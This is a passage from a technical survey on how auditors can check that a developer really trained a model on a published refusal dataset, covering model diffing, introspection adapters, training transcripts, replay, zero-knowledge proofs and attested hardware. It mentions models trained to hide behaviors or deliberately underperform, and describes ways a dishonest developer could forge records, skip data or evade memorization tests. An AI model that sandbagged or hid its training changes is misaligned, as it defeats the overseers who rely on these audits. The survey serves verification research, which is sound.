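One method scores each possible next token by doubling the fine-tuned model's log-probability and subtracting the base model's, so tokens that fine-tuning made more likely stand out. Text generated this way from openings as vague as "The" or "In" contained exact names, numbers and procedures from the training documents.

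| Study | Access needed | Models tested | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Activations | 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters | Broad subject found for 91% | 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models |
| Kocher and colleagues | Logits | One model with 52 hidden beliefs | Clues to at least a third of the beliefs | Not reported for this model |
| Brzozowski and colleagues | Log-probabilities | 20 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters | Specific facts recovered from 16 | Activation differences averaged 2.4 out of 5, where 4 meant specific facts |

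Nearly all of these models had been trained on a narrow subject, which makes the traces unusually strong. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of web text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. Kocher and colleagues did better with diluted data, but even their most diluted mixture was one-third fine-tuning data. The 20,000 refusals would be a far smaller share of a mixture like Tülu 3's.

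Some clues also appear regardless of what the model learned. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that puts activation differences into words. It identified the secret word for most models trained to play a guessing game, but words such as "book" and "song" appeared for every kind of fine-tuning. An auditor would need to run the same comparison on models with other fine-tuning before treating a word like "sorry" as evidence of safety training. The paper leaves comparisons of models before and after safety training to future work.

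### Asking the model what it learned

Models are unreliable when asked about their own training, but researchers can train them to give better answers. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) introduced a small add-on, or adapter, that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its behavior changed. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues extended the idea to larger models and more kinds of behavior. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behavior, and trained a single adapter that made every copy describe its own behavior. They then attached the adapter to models they had not used to train it.

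On a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviors, an AI investigator with the adapter identified the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, but it also produced false ones. It indicated deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models trained to underperform, and in 15.8% of answers from models with other hidden behaviors. A single statement from the adapter that a model had learned to refuse harmful requests would therefore be weak evidence that it had.

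Another of their experiments suggests that such descriptions reflect a model's behavior and not its training data. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of them, the adapter revealed that the model had stopped refusing, but it never mentioned the cipher. They point out that the ciphers' names appeared only in the users' messages, which the models did not learn to produce. The requests in a refusal dataset are also users' messages, so an adapter might describe the refusals but miss the requests that distinguish one dataset from another.

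Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, came closer to an ordinary audit. They collected 213 public fine-tuned models, scored their answers to 1,523 safety prompts, and trained adapters to report whether each model had become safer or riskier than its base model. The adapters worked to some extent on new models and new categories of harm. But the researchers derived the correct reports from the models' behavior, so an auditor can learn from an accurate report what a safety test would have shown, not which data caused the change.

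### Telling one refusal dataset from another

None of these experiments tested whether the methods can distinguish one refusal dataset from another. Doing so would probably be hard because of how the traces arise. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting on whatever all the fine-tuning examples have in common. In a refusal dataset, that is mostly the act of refusing, which all refusal datasets share. The methods might therefore show that a model had undergone some refusal training, but not which refusals the developer used.

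Other results support the same conclusion. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could recognize the subject area of a model's fine-tuning data, even for datasets the classifier had never seen. Because the signal carries over to new datasets, it can't by itself tell apart datasets on the same subject. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests to identify the model's family, rather than the refusals it learned.

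Weights have a similar limitation, because different texts can change a model in much the same way. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched public web text for documents that would change a base model as its fine-tuning had. On a news classification task, a model trained on the selected documents was 80% accurate, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the benchmark they hoped to match. The method worked even when none of the real training data was available to select. Finding that the published refusals would explain a change in the weights therefore doesn't show that they caused it.

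Accidental features of a dataset are the best prospects for recovery. Brzozowski and colleagues repeatedly recovered the name of a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, from models trained on unrelated subjects. For four of the five subjects, the AI system that wrote the training documents had used that name in 25% to 56% of them. The researchers also fine-tuned a small Llama model on a mixture of four reasoning datasets and identified all four, partly from the format of the questions. A refusal dataset with its own recurring names, layout or odd phrases might be recognizable in the same way.

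Such features may identify the system that wrote a dataset and not the dataset itself. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a test on seven real models, each trained on another model's answers. For all seven, the test picked the right source out of ten candidate systems. This could help an auditor distinguish the published refusals from replacements like those DeepSeek R1 wrote for Olmo 3, but it would not distinguish two refusal datasets written by the same system.

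Accidental features are also a poor guide to how much of a dataset the developer used. For the cake-baking documents, the name Elena Rodriguez appeared in 0.5% of the training data but in 49% of the recovered text. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) presents a more direct method for image generators, estimating the number of training images from how much the weights changed. When a language model is fine-tuned on a mixture of data, however, the refusals would account for only part of the change in its weights.

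To test whether any of these methods can distinguish refusal datasets, an auditor could fine-tune six copies of the base model, two on the published refusals and two on each of two other refusal datasets. The developer's other fine-tuning data would be mixed in for every copy. Someone who doesn't know which copy is which would then try to match each one to its dataset. Independent random guesses would get all six right about once in 729 attempts. At least one of the other two datasets should come from the same AI system as the published refusals, because otherwise the test might only show that the method can recognize which system wrote the refusals.

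## The view that only a record of training can settle it: training transcripts

A finished model holds only indirect evidence of how its developer made it. On this view, the developer should keep a record of the training run and give it to an auditor, who repeats some or all of the training and compares the results with the record. Choi and colleagues set out this approach in 2023 and called it Proof-of-Training-Data. One use they list is confirming that a developer did the safety training expected of it.

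### What the developer hands over

The protocol has a prover, here the developer, and a verifier, here the auditor. The developer provides a training transcript, a term from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It contains:

- *D*, the training data;
- *M*, the code and settings needed to repeat the run, including the learning rate and random seeds;
- *W*₀, *W*₁, …, *W*\*, the checkpoints from the start of training to the final weights.

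A good protocol has to meet two conditions. The first, which Choi and colleagues call faithfulness, is that the auditor should be able to tell if training on *D* could not have produced the checkpoints. A protocol that meets this condition should catch a developer that lists the 20,000 refusals but skips them during training. The second is uniqueness, which means the developer can't find another dataset that would also lead to *W*\* through a valid run. Without it, a developer could train with no refusals and afterwards construct a false history that included them. The simplest false history claims that training started from the final weights.

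### Repeating part of the run

The oldest check comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which used training records to settle who owns a model. A thief who has only the final weights must forge the checkpoints that the owner saved during training. The auditor picks a segment of the run, loads the checkpoint from its start, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed that a public data trust use the same check to confirm that a developer had trained only on the trust's data.

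The two results rarely match exactly, because computers round after each addition and different chips add numbers in different orders. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. The auditor therefore allows some error, measured against the distance the weights moved:

error = ‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖)

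Here *W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ are the developer's checkpoints before and after the segment, and *Ŵ*ᵢ is the auditor's result. If *W*ᵢ and *Ŵ*ᵢ are each 10 units from *W*ᵢ₋₁ and 0.5 units from each other, the error is 5%.

Forgers can exploit this tolerance and other weaknesses in the check. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes forgeries that work under many settings of the check and need a fraction of the computation earlier ones did. It concludes that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of optimization in deep learning.

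*Proof-of-Learning* also aimed to stop only forgers who spend less computing power than honest training would take. That makes sense for catching thieves but not for checking safety claims. Training on 20,000 refusals takes little computing power, so a developer that leaves them out probably has another reason, such as wanting a model that refuses less. Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the check to withstand any computationally feasible forgery.

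Repeating every segment would meet much of that standard, but it would take too much computing power for main training runs. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. They repeat only a few segments chosen at random and those flagged as suspicious by tests that need less computing power.

### The jump in memorization

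The cheaper tests rely on a pattern that Choi and colleagues found in the checkpoints. A model fits an example unusually well just after training on it, then partly forgets it. They measure this with a memorization score, which is the average loss on held-out examples minus the loss on the example in question:

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out data − loss on *d*

The held-out average corrects for general improvement, since training usually lowers the loss on similar text too. Suppose a refusal has a loss of 1.25 before a segment and 1.10 after it, while the held-out average falls from 1.20 to 1.18. The score rises from −0.05 to 0.08, a jump of 0.13. If the developer trained on the refusal in that segment, the score should usually jump more there than in the run's other segments.

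### A bound on the share of data skipped

For data subtraction, where a developer claims more data than it used, the auditor needs to know how many of the listed examples lack this jump. Choi and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Compute the jump for each held-out example, and set a cutoff that a small share of them fall below, such as 10%.
2. Compute the jump for a random sample of the examples that the developer lists for the segment.
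3. Find the share of listed examples below the cutoff. This is the "fraction below quantile", or FBQ.

Few examples that the developer really trained on should fall below the cutoff. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should. If the developer skipped a share κ of the listed examples, then

FBQ(listed) = (1 − κ) × FBQ(used) + κ × FBQ(held-out)

The term for used examples can't be negative, so dropping it gives

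κ ≤ FBQ(listed) / FBQ(held-out) = λ

The ratio λ is therefore an upper limit on the share skipped, apart from sampling error. Suppose that an auditor samples 1,000 of the 20,000 refusals, and that 0.5% of the refusals a developer really uses fall below the 10% cutoff. The expected results would be:

| Refusals skipped | Sampled refusals below the cutoff | λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 14.5 | 14.5% |
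| 10,000 | 52.5 | 52.5% |
| 18,000 | 90.5 | 90.5% |

The auditor doesn't need to know the 0.5% figure. Whatever the true figure is, a λ of 5% means that the developer skipped at most about 1,000 refusals. This upper limit is more useful to a certifier than a test of whether the developer used any of the data, which a developer can pass after training on a tenth of it. But a high λ doesn't prove that the developer lied, because the model may have memorized little. Choi and colleagues treat a high λ as a reason to repeat the segment.

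### Fixing the data order in advance

Uniqueness needs a different defense. A forger who can choose the order of the data, or add specially made examples, can steer the weights toward a chosen target. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the order from the data itself. The developer runs each example through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that changes unpredictably if the input changes at all. It then hashes all those strings together with a random number *r* of its own:

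seed = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*d*ₐ), *r*)

The seed determines the order of the examples and, for a model trained from scratch, the starting weights. Changing one character of one example produces an entirely different order. A developer that trained without the refusals and added them to its list later would have to explain why its checkpoints fit the old order and not the new one.

The auditor can test the listed order with the same memorization jumps. The auditor samples examples listed in a segment and counts how many have a larger jump at that segment than the median example in the whole dataset. If the listed order is false, about half should have a larger jump, and a count of 60 or more out of 100 would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

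This procedure also provides comparison texts. The developer leaves the last examples in the shuffled order out of training, so they differ from the rest only by chance. Leaving out 1% of a mixture the size of Tülu 3's would provide about 9,400 examples, including about 200 of the 20,000 refusals.

### Experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used released checkpoints from Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose makers had published the exact data order. They then simulated four kinds of false transcript.

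| False transcript | What the developer does | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data |
| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints between two others | No memorization of the listed data |
| Data addition | Trains on extra data that it doesn't list | Large weight changes, confirmed by repeating the segment |
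| Data subtraction | Skips some of the listed data | A high λ |

To test data subtraction, the researchers skipped 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the data. They repeated the test with 20 random seeds, sampling only 1% of the data each time. λ was close to zero for honest training and consistently higher when they skipped even 5% of the data. On honest segments of the Pythia runs, λ was low for the two larger models but too high to be useful for the smallest. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it stayed at about 5% even when checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart.

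These tests require about 1.3% as much computation as training did. The auditor computes losses for four sets of examples, each 1% the size of the training data, and computing a loss takes about a third as much work as a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3. Repeating segments requires additional computation.

Added data was harder to detect. Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text or 5% of computer code to a single segment, and the memorization test detected neither, because an auditor can't test examples that the developer hasn't listed. Repeating the training on that segment revealed both. But if a developer adds a modest amount of data to a few segments, the auditor may have no way to tell which ones to repeat.

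Later studies confirmed this weakness. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the memorization test could not reliably detect added data. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model while secretly nudging it toward chosen wrong answers. The nudging worked in 86% of cases, whether or not it also had to pass a memorization test modeled on Choi and colleagues'. Su and colleagues did not reproduce the full protocol, which also repeats random segments.

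For a safety claim, small additions matter most if they undo the refusals. A developer could train on all 20,000 refusals and then add a little unlisted data that makes the model more compliant. The memorization test would still correctly show that the developer had used the refusals.

### Applying the memorization test to refusals

Choi and colleagues tested main training runs, not fine-tuning. They found that memorization weakened toward the end of training as the learning rate fell. By then, the jumps for trained and held-out data largely overlapped in the smallest Pythia model but were still clearly different in the largest. Fine-tuning often uses low learning rates, which could weaken memorization in the same way. However, many membership tests detect fine-tuning data more easily than data from the main run.

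λ is more useful when the model memorizes its training data more strongly. Yin and colleagues' test on the released Tülu 3 model had an AUC of about 0.68. If the jumps follow bell curves and separate used from unused refusals as well as that test did, an honest developer would get a λ of about 26%, and the auditor couldn't rule out that it had skipped a quarter of the refusals. At an AUC of 0.9, λ would be about 1%. Yin and colleagues compared the finished model with its base model, so comparing checkpoints from just before and after training on the refusals should give a stronger signal.

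The auditor would also have to compute λ for the refusals alone, using held-out refusals to set the cutoff. If the developer skipped all the refusals in training, λ for a whole mixture like Tülu 3's would rise by only about two percentage points. The developer would need to save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data, because the order test can't work with fewer.

### Later systems that rely on repeating the training

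Researchers who followed Choi and colleagues have mostly relied more on repeating the training and less on memorization. *SciCheck* (2026) states that statistics alone cannot show that a developer computed the run it submitted. It requires the developer to publish a hash of each epoch's checkpoints before anyone draws the segments to check. The random numbers for the draw come from a source that doesn't exist until after the developer publishes the hash, such as the next block of a blockchain, so the developer can't prepare only the segments that the auditor will repeat.

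*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) removed the need for a tolerance by forcing the software to do every calculation in a fixed order. On matching hardware, 2,100 repeated steps of LoRA fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters all gave results identical to the last bit.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) got identical results on different kinds of hardware, including the processors in ordinary laptops. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model over 80,957 steps and published the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step, and many volunteers could together cover the whole run. However, they did this for a main training run, not for safety fine-tuning.

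Su and colleagues instead kept a tolerance but measured it more carefully. They repeated honest training on several types of chip to see how much the gradients, which determine each weight update, normally differ. They wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps when the training setup stayed the same, and at most 1.1% when they reused the tolerance in a different setup. In one simulated cheat, a form of data subtraction, the developer skipped a tenth of every batch. The researchers caught this every time they checked an affected part of the run, and in the language model the gradients typically differed by tens of thousands of times the tolerance.

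Liu and Sharma's method does the checking during training. A program on the developer's machines records a compact summary of the weights and data at every update and repeats a random 1% of updates. The auditor then checks the resulting certificate. In their tests, the method detected added, skipped and swapped data with near certainty when the amounts were large enough to matter for data poisoning. The practical version assumes that a developer can't tamper with a deliberately obscured program running on its own computers, and a regulator might not want to rely on that assumption.

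| System | Largest model tested | How closely results must match | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | Exactly, on matching hardware | 13% to 50% more training time for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | Exactly, on many kinds of hardware | Training takes about 5 times as long |
| Su and colleagues | 4 billion | Within a measured tolerance | 14% more computing, including checks on 5% of the run |
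| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Within a small tolerance | Up to 19% more training time |

### How many batches to repeat

Spot checks work well against a developer that skips all the refusals. Suppose the 20,000 refusals are scattered at random through a mixture of 939,344 examples, split into 7,339 batches of 128. About 94% of the batches would contain at least one refusal, so repeating a single random batch would probably expose the lie, if the comparison is precise enough to detect a missing example.

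A developer that skips 2,000 refusals at random changes about 24% of the batches, and an auditor who repeats ten batches has a 93% chance of finding at least one that changed. But the developer knows the order in advance, so it could instead skip refusals in the batches that contain the most of them. That would change only about 300 batches and cut the auditor's chance to about one in three. Repeating 100 batches would raise the chance to about 98%. If the developer skips only 20 refusals, an auditor who repeats 100 batches would catch it at most about a quarter of the time.

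Looking for suspicious batches may not help an auditor find skipped updates. Xia and colleagues tried to save work by concentrating on steps with an unusual reported loss or weight change. The most unusual 15% of steps included 9 of the 15 where they had raised the learning rate but only 1 of the 15 where they had skipped the update. In one comparison, the method took 38% longer than random selection to reach the same chance of finding skipped updates. An auditor worried about missing refusals should therefore choose batches at random or repeat them all.

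### Repeating the whole fine-tuning stage

Fine-tuning runs are often short enough to repeat in full. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, took 115 seconds to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model on 2,048 examples, and 63 seconds to fine-tune one with 8 billion. At those speeds, one pass over the 20,000 refusals would take about 19 minutes for the larger model and 10 for the smaller. One pass over a mixture the size of Tülu 3's would take about 15 and 8 hours, or more if the examples were longer. Even the fivefold slowdown that Donaghy and colleagues accepted would be practical at this scale.

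A full repeat could work like this:

1. Before fine-tuning, the developer gives the auditor hashes of the base model, the data, the code and the settings, and derives the data order from the hash of the data.
2. The developer fine-tunes the model with software that does its calculations in a fixed order, and deposits the hash of the final weights.
3. The auditor reads the code and the data, repeats the training on the same type of hardware and compares the weights.
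4. The auditor confirms that the released model has those weights.

If the weights match exactly, the declared training produces the released model. The auditor doesn't need to estimate how much a model memorizes or how unrelated models would score. A match also rules out unlisted additions after the declared starting point, however small, because any extra update would almost certainly change the weights.

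An auditor can get an exact match only if the developer planned for it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that developers can usually make training repeatable on one type of machine and one software version by fixing the random seeds and using deterministic settings. They generally can't get the same bits from different chips or software versions without special tools. If a developer trained a model without these precautions, the auditor has to accept an approximate match.

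An approximate match could still reveal missing refusals. Choi and colleagues found that adding about 3% more data to a segment changed a small Pythia model's weights measurably more than hardware noise did. The refusals are about 2% of the example mixture. To find out whether the comparison is sensitive enough, the auditor could repeat the stage several times as declared and once without the refusals. If the released model is no closer to the declared runs than to the one without refusals, the comparison can't settle the claim.

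Noise can also hide changes. Su and colleagues let a cheating developer make any change within the tolerance of a *Proof-of-Learning* comparison. The developer's attempts to change chosen answers all failed when the researchers compared the 4-billion-parameter model's weights after every step, but all succeeded when they compared the weights only every 2,000 steps. Differences from noise build up between comparisons, so less frequent comparisons need a larger tolerance. An auditor who accepts an approximate match should therefore compare many checkpoints, not only the final weights.

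### What a matching repeat can miss

Repeating the training doesn't help if the declared training is a sham. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of "training" code that overwrites the weights with values stored in the data instead of learning from it. A subtler program could read all 20,000 refusals and multiply their contribution to each update by zero. Rerunning either program would reproduce the weights exactly, so the auditor has to read the code. A public fine-tuning program that the auditor already knows would be safer.

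The rest of the data can also cancel the effect of the refusal examples. A developer could list all 20,000 refusals alongside thousands of examples in which the model complies with similar requests. Unlike a test of the finished model, the transcript shows those examples, but someone has to look for them.

Another gap is that the auditor has to accept the base model from which fine-tuning starts as given. A main training run starts from random weights, which Choi and colleagues can tie to the hash of the data. Liu and Sharma's certificates also cover only training from a declared starting state. This gap matters less for a claim that the developer used the refusals, because the repeated run shows that the developer trained on them after that point. But an auditor can't tell from the fine-tuning transcript what the model had learned earlier.

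### Reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the same exception for checks that repeat training between checkpoints. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses during training, so no complete dataset exists to hash beforehand. If a developer uses reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning but records only the supervised stage, the auditor can confirm that the supervised stage used the 20,000 refusals but can't connect that stage to the released model.

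The memorization test would probably be weak here even if the developer hashed its list of requests in advance. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that requests the base model already handles well often cause only small updates. Harmful requests the model already refused would therefore look much like requests the developer had skipped.

Repeating the training seems more promising. The developer could fix the requests and the grading program in advance, then record every response, its score and the random seed used to generate it. The auditor would load a checkpoint, regenerate some of the responses, grade them and repeat the updates. The arithmetic would have to be exactly reproducible both when generating responses and when training on them, which the systems above have not demonstrated for safety training.

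*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a record of this kind for reinforcement learning in two small environments. Every action and weight update goes into a chain of hashes, so later changes to the record would be detectable. The record's designers caution that even an unaltered and repeatable record doesn't establish that the claimed training procedure produced it, because the program that wrote it may have written false entries. To check this, an auditor would have to repeat the weight updates as well as the model's actions.

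### Who can see the transcript

Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor is allowed to see the data, code and weights, and can keep them secret. A company with a closed model may refuse to hand them over. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

In the method proposed by Jin and colleagues, the developer keeps the weights. The developer saves intermediate results during fine-tuning and gives the auditor only their hashes. The auditor then picks small blocks of the calculation, and a protected part of a processor on the developer's side repeats them and reports whether the results match. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the method made training 11% to 28% slower and took 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage per 2,048 examples, or roughly 2 to 3 terabytes for the 20,000 refusals.

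## Proof by cryptography and by attested hardware

Cryptographers and hardware researchers have developed other ways to prove facts about a training run while keeping the data and weights secret. In these methods, the developer first records its data and model in a form that it can't change later.

### Commitments

A commitment is a short string that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The developer draws a random number ρ, combines it with the file *m* and publishes

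*c* = *H*(*m*, ρ)

where *H* is a hash function. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, require a commitment to be hiding, so that *c* reveals nothing about *m*, and binding, so that the developer can't find a second file that gives the same *c*. The random number protects files that other people could guess. Without it, anyone could hash the 20,000 published refusals and see whether the result matched.

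With a large dataset, the developer can build a Merkle tree by committing to each example separately, then hashing the commitments together in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. To show that one refusal is on the list, the developer reveals that refusal, its random number and one neighboring hash from each level of the tree. For a mixture of 939,344 examples, the size of Tülu 3's, that means 20 neighboring hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long. The developer could do this for all 20,000 published refusals without showing the other 919,344 examples. This would prove that the refusals were on its list, but not that it trained on the list.

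### What a zero-knowledge proof of training covers

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can show that it has a dataset and starting weights matching two given commitments, and that running a particular training program on them produces weights matching a third. An honest developer can always convince the auditor, a dishonest one has a negligible chance of doing so, and the auditor learns nothing else about the data or weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that such proofs don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

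The developer has to prove every training step, and the weights at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, did this for single steps of LoRA fine-tuning. Each proof covers the model's predictions, the calculation of the gradients and the update to the small adapter that LoRA trains. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer rounds the model's numbers and redoes the calculation in whole numbers modulo a large prime.
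2. It proves the matrix multiplications with a procedure called sumcheck.
3. For functions that are hard to express as additions and multiplications, such as softmax, it proves that every pair of input and output appears in a public table.
4. It shows that the numbers in these proofs agree with its commitments at randomly chosen points.

Sumcheck lets the auditor check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds. In each round, the auditor sends a random number and the developer replies with a simple polynomial. A false answer requires a false polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. Two different straight lines, for example, cross at most once. If the auditor can choose from about 2²⁵⁵ points, the probability that a false sum of a billion terms passes all 30 rounds with polynomials of degree 2 is at most 60/2²⁵⁵, or about 10⁻⁷⁵.

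### Why the proofs cost so much

Liao and colleagues tested six language models with up to 13 billion parameters, using one training example per step. Proving a step took 122 to 249 seconds on one high-end chip, and making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the proving time at about 1,000 times that of the training step.

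AI chips are fast at arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many cryptographic proofs use numbers about 256 bits long. A proof must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one step of a 7-billion-parameter model, these values and the rest of the proof take up about 2.9 terabytes in total. The proof fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

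Short refusals take less time to prove, although they make most statistical tests weaker. When Xia and colleagues ran the zkLoRA software on a 13-billion-parameter model, a step with 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds. Their timing breakdown implies about 45 seconds for 64 tokens. Proving one pass over the 20,000 refusals on one chip would therefore take about 10 days if each had 64 tokens, and about 76 days if each had 2,048. A mixture the size of Tülu 3's would take between 16 months and 10 years. A developer could divide the work among many chips, because it can prove the steps separately after the run.

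Checking the proofs can also take longer than repeating the training. Liao and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds to check one training step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, checking 20,000 steps would take about 19 hours, while repeating them would take about 19 minutes at the speed Jin and colleagues reported for a slightly larger model. An auditor who is allowed to see everything therefore has little reason to ask for such a proof.

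A developer can make checking faster by folding the proofs for all the steps into one. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report that the certificate for a whole run is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. The developer first commits to a list of data sources and to quotas for how much of each to use. For a safety claim, a quota could require at least 2% of every pass to come from the refusal dataset. Akgül and colleagues don't state the size of their models, so it is hard to judge how far their method would scale.

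| System | Model | Proving time | Size of proof or commitments | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 882 seconds per training iteration | 1.6 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | Language model, 13 billion parameters (OPT) | 249 seconds per step, plus 554 for commitments | 233 MB of commitments | 3.7 seconds per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | Language model, size not stated | 17 to 31 seconds per step | 4 to 6 MB for the run | Under 0.2 seconds for the run |

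*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for Kaizen, an earlier system that proves updates to all of a model's weights. The paper also cites a system that took 100 hours to prove that a developer had trained a 41,000-parameter model with a particular privacy method. The 13-billion-parameter results are for single steps with adapters, so a developer that fine-tunes all of a large model's weights still has no practical way to prove it cryptographically.

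The proof also applies only to training done with the rounded calculation, so the developer would have to release the model trained that way instead of one trained in the usual way. The released model would be slightly worse, since Akgül and colleagues found that their approximations raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%.

### Proving a score instead of a training run

Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by leaving the training out of the proof. The developer commits to its finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves what probability the model assigns to them. The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a text of 512 tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model, they estimate 131 seconds to produce the proof and less than half a second to check it. They added up separate measurements of the model's main operations to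 get these estimates, so a complete proof could take longer.

The method could make the statistical tests usable on closed models, because it can also show how much better a model predicts chosen texts than an earlier version does. A developer could commit to its base model and its finished model, then prove how much the probability of each refusal rose between them. With 87 pairs of published and held-back refusals, scored by both models, the developer would have to prove 348 scores, which would take about 13 hours at 131 seconds each. The auditor would see the scores but not the weights. The result would still be statistical evidence, with all the problems of choosing comparison texts, but the developer couldn't falsify the scores.

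*ZKPROV* (2025) takes another shortcut, linking a model's answers to a claimed dataset without proving every training step. This takes much less computation than a full proof, but an auditor who wants to know whether the refusals affected the weights needs evidence about the training steps.

### Attested hardware

A developer can instead run the training on a processor that keeps a signed record of it, called an attestation. The attestation contains hashes of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Software on the machine can't read the signing key, so the developer can't sign a false record. The auditor relies on the chip's design rather than on mathematics, as they would with a zero-knowledge proof.

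Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe an early example called AICert, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, built with the startup Mithril Security. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. When the machine starts, the TPM records hashes of its basic software. It then adds hashes of the training code, the data and, after fine-tuning, the weights. A TPM adds each measurement to a register by calculating

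new value = *H*(old value, measurement)

Software that loads later can add to this record but can't remove what is already there. An auditor with a copy of the data can hash it and check that the hash matches the record.

AICert was a proof of concept that worked only for fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's Azure cloud. No third party had audited it, and it did not check for deliberately corrupted data.

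Later systems protect the training while it runs. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that other software on the machine can't read or change, even if the machine's operator controls that software. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combined one on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100, an AI training chip with similar protection. The team fine-tuned three language models with LoRA on about 52,000 instruction-response pairs. The largest, Llama 3.1 8B, took about four and a half hours.

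The attestation covered the base model, the settings, the data and the finished model. Producing it added at most 2.3% to the training time on the same protected machines. The protection also slows training, but *Atlas* (2025) cites experiments in which it added less than 10% for models such as Llama 2. Attested hardware is therefore far more practical than a zero-knowledge proof for a full fine-tuning mixture.

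Large datasets create a difficulty because training programs often leave them on an unprotected disk and read the examples in random order. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each example *d*ᵢ together with its position *i* as the program reads it, and multiply the results:

*h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*) modulo a large prime

The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so the auditor can compare it with the expected value no matter how the program shuffled the data. Skipping, altering or repeating a refusal would change the product. Hashing took about 2.4 milliseconds per example, or 48 seconds for 20,000 refusals.

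### Whom the auditor has to trust

An auditor who accepts an attestation has to trust Intel and NVIDIA to have designed their chips correctly and kept their signing keys safe. Chantasantitam and colleagues also do not analyze physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the memory or swapping chips. That makes sense for a customer who rents a machine from a cloud company and worries about its software. In a safety audit, however, the developer has a reason to cheat and may own the building where the machines are kept. The auditor should therefore ask for the training to take place at a neutral site, or for somebody to seal and inspect the machines.

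Software flaws are another weakness. Most attestations record what a protected machine loaded at the start, along with hashes of its inputs and outputs. In a second paper, *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) warn that someone who exploits a bug in a common AI library could change the model after the software had measured it, and the record would look normal. A dishonest developer might deliberately leave such a bug in its own code.

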